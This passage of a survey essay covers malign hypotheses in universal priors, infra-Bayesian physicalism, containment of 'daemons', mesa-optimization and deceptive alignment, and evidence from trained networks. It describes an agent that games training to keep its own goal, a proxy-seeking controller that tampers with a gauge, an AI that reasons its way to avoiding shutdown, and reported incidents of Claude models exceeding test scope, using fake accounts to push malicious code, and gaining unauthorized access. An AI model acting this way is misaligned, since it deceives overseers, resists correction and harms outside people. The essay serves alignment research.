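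Christiano was wary of the whole approach because an attacker could exploit any flaw left in the prior. Kosoy thought most flaws would be harmless, because attackers in a universe that a flawed prior favors would probably share the flaw and therefore aim at universes like their own. She had also argued that if a simulation hypothesis had a very large lead, we would probably be in a simulation, but she later marked that argument as wrong.

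A more direct repair would be to use a prior that excludes simulation hypotheses altogether. In *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, Kosoy calls this an "atheist prior" and suggests that designers might use metacosmology to construct it, but warns that this might be very difficult in practice. Researchers who learned enough metacosmology to build such a prior would also expose themselves to blackmail by possible simulators, and would have to commit in advance to refusing their demands.

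### Removing the bridge rules

Kosoy and Alexander Appel took a more radical step in late 2021 with infra-Bayesian physicalism, which they have since renamed Formal Computational Realism. Infra-Bayesianism is their method for learning when no hypothesis is entirely true. A hypothesis can leave part of the world unspecified by allowing a set of probability distributions, and the agent chooses the action with the best worst case over that set. For example, a hypothesis can describe a pattern in every second reading of a gauge and leave the other readings unspecified. An ordinary Bayesian learner with a wrong model of those other readings may fail to learn even the pattern.

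Physicalism adds hypotheses that describe the universe and the computations it runs from no particular point of view. As Kosoy explained to Filan, the agent knows its own source code and searches the hypothetical universe for places where that code is running. It expects to observe the inputs that the code receives there. This search replaces the separate bridge rules that the hypothesis would otherwise need. In the worked example, only the 400 bits for Earth's universe and the 450 for Mu's remain, so Earth leads by 50 bits.

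Kosoy's argument for this change goes beyond Mu. If somebody throws a towel over an AI's camera, all its pixels turn black. A Cartesian agent may find it plausible that the laws of physics change at that moment, because "all pixels are black" is a short description of an event in its own experience. A description of the same event in terms of physics is very long, and no scientist would consider a law that depended on it. Some Cartesian agents might discover physicalism if they have a computer on which they can run short versions of their own code. Kosoy thinks the theory would still matter, because without it designers would misjudge which hypothesis their AI ends up with.

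In the first version of physicalism, an agent could not treat the running of a computation as bad in itself. Kosoy calls this odd restriction on values the monotonicity principle. If a user wanted certain simulated minds not to exist, an AI built on the theory would ignore that wish. In a later comment on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy called this by far the biggest problem with the framework and reported a proposed solution. The post *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* followed in April 2025. David Matolcsi, who had published a mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism in February 2023, extended his criticism to physicalism, which he noted is the basis of Kosoy's plan for an aligned AI.

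### An AI that shares its user's beliefs

Kosoy first called that plan PreDCA, then Physicalist Superimitation, and now calls it Computational Superimitation. The AI is meant to pursue the same goals as its user, but much more effectively. For each hypothesis about the universe, it finds all the agents in that universe, picks out the user, and works out what the user wants. It discards hypotheses with no user or more than one. Then it chooses the policy that does best on average across the remaining hypotheses, judging the policy under each one by the values of the user in it.

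To find agents, the AI needs a measure of agency. In Kosoy's tentative version, a system scores highly if a short description of a goal and a set of beliefs accounts for behavior that only a long program could match. The goal "do whatever this system does" does not raise the score, since it takes as long to describe as the system itself. A reader objected that programs which explicitly search for the best action can be short, so they would score low despite being strongly agentic. Kosoy agreed, and regards this version as a toy model that needs replacing with one that takes computing time into account.

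The AI identifies the user by cause and effect. If it starts up in a room where one person is reading its screen and its camera is pointed at them, that person and the AI influence each other more directly than the AI and anyone else do. The AI imitates the user as they were before it began to influence them, so it gains nothing by changing them.

The final part of the 2023 update connects this plan to daemons. Kosoy calls an AI aligned if it approximately maximizes what the user values, as judged by the user's own beliefs. An AI whose initial beliefs differ too much from the user's might settle on a hypothesis that the user would never accept, such as Mu. She therefore treats malign inner optimizers as a failure to share beliefs. Her hope of preventing this failure rests on her informal Physicalist Agreement Conjecture, that two physicalist agents in the same universe will reach similar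 beliefs if they start with similar priors and share most of their evidence.

This fails for Cartesian agents, because each treats its own experience as special. Simulators have more reason to simulate a powerful AI than its operator, so the AI would take the idea of a simulation more seriously than the operator does. Under physicalism, Mu cannot simulate the AI's view of the plant without also simulating the operator whom the AI observes. The operator's mind is then one of the computations running in Mu's universe, so a physicalist operator must take Mu just as seriously as the AI does. This prevents the AI from being deceived alone, although both it and the operator could still be wrong.

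Kosoy herself raises several doubts. A crude simulation of the operator might fool the AI without counting as the operator. She replies that the simulation would have to be good enough for the AI not to notice, and that the AI could also accept crude copies when it looks for its user. It is unclear whether humans reason as physicalists. Their priors will also differ somewhat from the AI's, which can matter in a world with traps. In 2023 she described the whole plan as an informal model that was not yet a rigorous toy version.

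### Sealing the computation

None of these measures stops a non-Cartesian daemon, which bypasses the AI's legitimate outputs. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* gives the example of a model that develops a row-hammer attack during training, accessing some memory cells so rapidly that neighboring ones change their contents. Kosoy's 2018 remedy is homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data without decrypting it. A daemon inside such a computation could not read or usefully manipulate anything around it.

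The protection depends on two assumptions. The mathematical conjecture behind the encryption must hold even against quantum computers. Quantum computers must also be able to simulate physics efficiently, or at least any physics they can't simulate this way must be out of the daemon's reach. The designers would generate the key from quantum randomness and keep it far from the AI's hardware. The plant would still need decrypted commands for its valves, so encryption does nothing against Mu.

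The drawback is a very large loss of speed, which could leave an aligned AI far behind unaligned competitors. Kosoy thought the loss might be tolerable if hardware were already much more powerful than the AI needed, or if a national or international project could afford orders of magnitude more computing power than anyone else.

Kosoy's alternative is formal verification. Engineers would model the software, the hardware and the immediate surroundings, and prove that nothing inside an intact system can break it. They would also prove that very little information can leave except through the legitimate outputs. They probably cannot eliminate this leak, so someone would have to show that the aligned AI defeats any daemon that uses it. Kosoy did not know what physical assumptions that argument would need. A simple model is easier to verify, but a more complicated one may allow better physical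 protection and faster hardware. A mature AI might design its own defenses, though the engineers would have to contain any daemons until then.

The 2023 update adds a case in which the AI unintentionally lets a malign agent escape. An AI that can run arbitrary programs, and firmly believes that running them has no side effects, might run one that contains such an agent. Kosoy suggests randomly varying the exact code on each run, which would make it harder for such a program to exploit a particular hardware flaw.

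### The agenda since 2023

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* no longer has a separate part on daemons. It names five key problems: limited computing power, guarantees that hold in each particular environment, values about things the agent does not observe, Cartesian privilege, and a theory of which systems are agents. Cartesian privilege, Kosoy's name for the problem with the Cartesian standpoint, is the closest to daemons, and she writes that thinking about Christiano's acausal attack led her to formulate it. Traps now belong to the problem of guarantees. Even with only a few simple hypotheses, finding a nearly optimal plan in a world with traps is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method exists.

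In a later comment on the update, she reports progress on regret bounds for infra-Bayesian learners. The results cover bandits, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options without lasting consequences, and a theory that generalizes known bounds for learners that can start over after each episode. Neither setting includes the irreversible decision that Mu's attack depends on. She also says that finding a prior that is rich, favors simplicity and allows efficient computation is still very much an open problem, with some preliminary results. A first paper on "stringological" sequence prediction followed in April 2026.

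The approach also falls within the scope of public research funding, since the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) includes learning theory among the research areas of its Alignment Project. AISI's *Learning Theory* names a hidden optimizer as one way a model that does well in training might act unsafely elsewhere.

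## Whether training produces optimizers with their own goals

Hidden optimizers might arise from ordinary training as well as from other universes, and Hubinger and colleagues described how in 2019. They call a system an optimizer if it searches among possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it represents internally. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, is an optimizer, since it adjusts the network's parameters in small steps to improve a score, which they call the base objective. If the trained network also searches, it is an inner optimizer, and the objective of its search is called the mesa-objective. No programmer chooses the mesa-objective. Training selects networks by their outputs, so it can keep any mesa-objective that leads to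 good outputs on the training data.

### Why training might favor search

Simple rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, so training has no reason to produce a network that searches for moves. Hubinger and colleagues expect search to pay off in more varied environments, and they illustrate this with a toy model. It measures optimization in bits, each of which halves the set of remaining options. Suppose that training supplies P bits and that the network will face N kinds of situation, each requiring a completely different policy. Finding a network that can do x bits of search for itself uses up f(x) of the P bits, and training spreads the rest evenly over the situations. The total for each situation, in bits, is then

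(P − f(x))/N + x.

The model assumes that training settles on the x that makes this total largest.

Suppose training supplies 1,000 bits for the water plant's network. A network that can pick the best of a million valve plans does about 20 bits of search, and finding such a network might take 500 of the 1,000 bits. If 10 kinds of situation arise at the plant, fixed rules get 100 bits for each kind, while the searching network gets only 70 (50 from the remaining training bits and 20 from search). If 100 kinds arise, fixed rules get 10 bits for each and the searching network gets 25 (5 from training and 20 from search).

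A preference for short programs has a similar effect. The list of turns through one long maze may be longer than a general method for solving mazes, so a learner that favors brevity might find the general method even if it trains on a single maze. A penalty on running time favors rules worked out in advance. But it may also favor a crude objective over the intended one, because a network needs less time to work out how to achieve a crude objective.

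None of this shows that gradient descent can find a network that searches. Gradient descent makes small improvements, and a partly formed search procedure may not improve the network's performance.

### From proxies to deception

Suppose the plant's designers reward a network for safe pressure in the pipes. The network might instead search for actions that produce a normal reading on the gauge. Both objectives lead to the same valve settings until the network discovers, after training, that closing the small pipe that feeds the gauge also produces a normal reading. Hubinger and colleagues call this proxy alignment. They think training pushes towards it, partly because many objectives fit the same training data and partly because proxies require less reasoning. For example, a child who dislikes pain avoids stubbing a toe without having to work out, as a child who cared only about spreading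 genes would, that the injury slightly lowers the chance of reproducing twenty years later.

In deceptive alignment, the network has the wrong objective but has learned what training rewards, and it performs well so that training won't change its objective. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent on a grid whose objective is to reach corner B, while its trainers reward it for reaching corner A. It will run five times, and training can change it after each of the first two runs but not later. If it went to B in the first run, training would replace its objective and it would reach B only once, whereas going to A in the first two runs would let it go to B in the other three.

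The agent needs an objective that extends beyond the next change to its parameters, or it would gain nothing by protecting that objective. It must also know roughly what training selects for. Finally, it must expect the threat of modification to end. Hubinger and colleagues think a capable network could learn about its training from ordinary data. For example, a network that forecasts technology stocks might receive information about how companies build AI. They are less sure what would produce an objective that extends so far, although tasks that require planning from one episode to the next might encourage it.

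Longer training may not fix an agent's objective. Training penalizes the agent when it pursues its own objective, which may move that objective closer to the intended one. But once the agent behaves perfectly for strategic reasons, its outputs barely depend on its objective, so training has almost nothing to correct.

### Comparison with a malign hypothesis

Mu likewise kept its weight until noon, but in other respects it differs from a deceptive inner optimizer.

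| | Malign hypothesis | Deceptive inner optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| Where the agent comes from | The prior includes every program, and the agent evolves in a universe that one of them describes | Gradient descent builds it in small steps |
| What it wants | Whatever its civilization values | Often something that went along with reward in training |
| Other universes | It must reason about who uses the prior there | It only has to understand its own training |
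| More data | No effect until it deviates, which rules it out | May correct the objective early on, but has little effect once the agent deceives |

An inner optimizer may be harder to produce than Mu, because nearly every step towards it has to improve performance, whereas the Mu hypothesis has some weight from the start. But an inner optimizer needs far less knowledge to do harm. After an error, an AI that discards Mu can fall back on the Earth hypothesis, whereas a network in use has no rival hypothesis, and nothing corrects it if training has ended.

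Trainers could try to expose wrong objectives by searching for situations in which they lead to bad behavior. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that this might be very difficult. If training reaches objectives with shorter descriptions more easily, a base objective that takes 30 bits to describe has about a billion alternatives that are easier to reach, and trainers would have to distinguish it from all of them.

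### Christiano's question about minimal circuits

In *Open question* (May 2018), Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem can be a daemon. A circuit is a network of logic gates, and a small one cannot do much computing. Christiano blamed the daemons in Solomonoff's method on "too much compute" and suspected that selecting only for efficiency would avoid them. If a daemon deliberates about whether to predict well and always decides to, a smaller circuit could predict well without the deliberation. He did not find a proof. The most obvious kind would give an efficient procedure for turning the daemon's circuit into the smaller one, but no such procedure would work if the daemon's circuit had been cryptographically scrambled.

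Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, argued that the smallest circuit can be deceptive. He assumes a set of tasks for which the smallest adequate circuit works by learning, searching for a good policy for the task at hand and then running it. He also assumes that the policy it finds is deceptive for at least one of these tasks. He then merges the tasks into one. Each run of the merged task starts in one of the original tasks and stays there, with the same actions and rewards. A circuit does well on the merged task exactly when it does well on average over the original ones, so the same circuit is the smallest for both. When a run starts in a task for which the circuit finds a deceptive policy, the circuit runs that policy.

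A controller might have to run any of a thousand water plants after reading that plant's records. Storing rules for every plant might take too many gates, so the smallest controller might instead train a model on the records it receives. Requiring a small circuit makes this learning procedure efficient, but the requirement doesn't apply to the models the procedure finds, and one of them might be a Turncoat. Hubinger says that getting the circuit to apply the same requirement to the models it learns is an open problem.

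One commenter pointed out that the proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive" and would work for any property, so the result depends entirely on the assumptions. Another doubted that the smallest circuit would learn at all, since it could contain a good policy for each task directly. Hubinger replied that a table of answers, unlike a learning procedure, grows with the number of tasks. He would be surprised, for example, if anything found the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function faster than a method like gradient descent. The commenter conceded the point about tables but still expected well-chosen rules to beat learning.

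The assumption that a learned policy might be deceptive rests on an argument about simplicity that Hubinger credits to Christiano. Many short programs pursue simple goals with great computing power, and most simple goals are not the designers' goals. Hubinger cautions in a footnote that this argument does not carry over straightforwardly to real machine learning, because it concerns the limit of perfect capabilities and can miss what happens in weaker systems. For the universal prior, that limit is uncomputable. His answer therefore extends the worry about simplicity to learners that select for efficiency, but adds no independent evidence that the worry is justified.

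### Whether one guarantee covers both

In a reply to Byrnes in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Kosoy compares the single guarantee she hopes for to those in cryptography. A cryptographic theorem can show, without listing the possible attacks, that a protocol withstands all of them if some mathematical assumption holds.

Byrnes doubts that such a proof can come before a solution to the problem of inner goals, because he thinks finding good hypotheses resembles playing a video game. A thinker tries different moves, such as looking for an analogy or testing a pattern, and often learns only much later which ones were worthwhile. An AI that helps someone invent microscopes might have to notice that a branch of mathematics bears on lenses, adopt the subgoal of understanding it, and plan how to reach that subgoal. The same AI might conclude that it would understand more if nobody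 could switch it off, and any proof that it performs well would already have to rule out that possibility.

Kosoy agrees that a capable AI must learn which thoughts to pursue, and says she is trying to formalize this in a framework she calls Turing reinforcement learning. She denies that her approach assumes a simple Bayesian algorithm, since many kinds of algorithm could satisfy a regret bound. She claims that every reasonable reinforcement learner satisfies one, relative to some natural prior, as its horizon grows. She concedes that researchers do not yet know how to describe that prior for deep learning, or how fast the regret shrinks.

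That gap is central to the dispute, because a regret bound relative to a prior that strongly favors Mu would not ensure that the flush valve stays shut. Kosoy's guarantee therefore needs a good prior, and Byrnes expects building one to be almost as hard as the whole problem of AI safety.

Kosoy herself describes a danger that lies between a malign hypothesis and an inner optimizer. A Cartesian agent might learn physicalism by adopting a hypothesis that is itself a physicalist agent, with a goal such as maximizing the probability that the Cartesian agent assigns to it. At the plant, such an agent inside the AI would predict the gauge well to keep the AI's confidence. It might protect the AI from Mu, but the AI would then depend on an agent with its own aims. Physicalists inside different Cartesian agents would also have different goals, so the agreement Kosoy expects among physicalists might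 fail, and severe misalignment could follow.

Such a hypothesis must be simpler than the AI that contains it, which reduces performance. Kosoy speculates that humans may reason about physics this way, and that the reduced performance might explain why science took so long to begin. She has not worked out detailed examples of the danger.

### Evidence from trained networks

The clearest known case of an inner optimizer is a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network's trainers rewarded good play but did not program it to plan. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush and colleagues, 2025) found signs of search by training simple classifiers to read plans from such a network's internal activity. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker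 and colleagues, 2025) then worked out much of the mechanism.

The researchers identified 59 channels in the network's memory that represent where a box or the player will move. The network extends these paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a path and erase it, and when two paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the other. When the researchers deleted what the 59 channels had stored from earlier steps, the rate of solved puzzles fell by 57.6%. Deleting it from the other 37 channels lowered the rate by 10.5%, while deleting it from a random 37 of the 59 lowered it by 41.3%. Changing the activity in the box channels made the network choose a different move in 86.3% of cases. Four other networks they examined had the same kinds of components.

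Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that there are inner optimizers that act as agents. They also found a mismatch between the network's objective and its reward. The reward falls by 0.1 with every step, but the channels do not represent the length of a plan. The network usually takes the shorter of two paths only because that path connects first, and the researchers made it take the longer one. This is strong evidence of learned planning and of a harmless difference in goals. It is less certain that the network fully meets the 2019 definition, which requires an explicit objective, because the researchers infer the objective from the channels' behavior. Nothing they found suggests that the network models its own training, as deception would require.

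Researchers have not settled whether large language models optimize a goal internally, and the evidence about their goals comes mostly from behavior. In 2026 AISI tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately enabled internet access, and the model ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

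These runs show misaligned behavior in pursuit of an assigned goal. They do not show that the model had a separate goal, and its actions alone cannot reveal whether it searches internally. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better. Training may have improved them, or they may have recognized that they were being tested. A deceptive model would need to recognize tests, but a model can recognize tests without having a hidden goal.

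Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, rates severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment as "very unlikely". The report acknowledges that the company may underestimate how often models recognize evaluations and how capable they are of acting covertly. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report for the evaluation group METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was relatively brief and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. It assesses the company's evidence and does not demonstrate an inner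 optimizer or a misaligned goal.

Better evidence may be hard to get. The researcher Ajeya Cotra notes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) also finds it hard to tell whether a model that does well on alignment tests has merely been trained to game them.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during security tests. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar severity. These incidents show harmful behavior under false instructions, which is not enough to establish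 an inner optimizer or a misaligned goal. They also did not involve an acausal attack, since the models got the idea of a simulation from their instructions and did not have to estimate which universes might simulate an AI. None of the studies of trained networks described here tests whether a model would make such an estimate or act on it, as the acausal attack requires.
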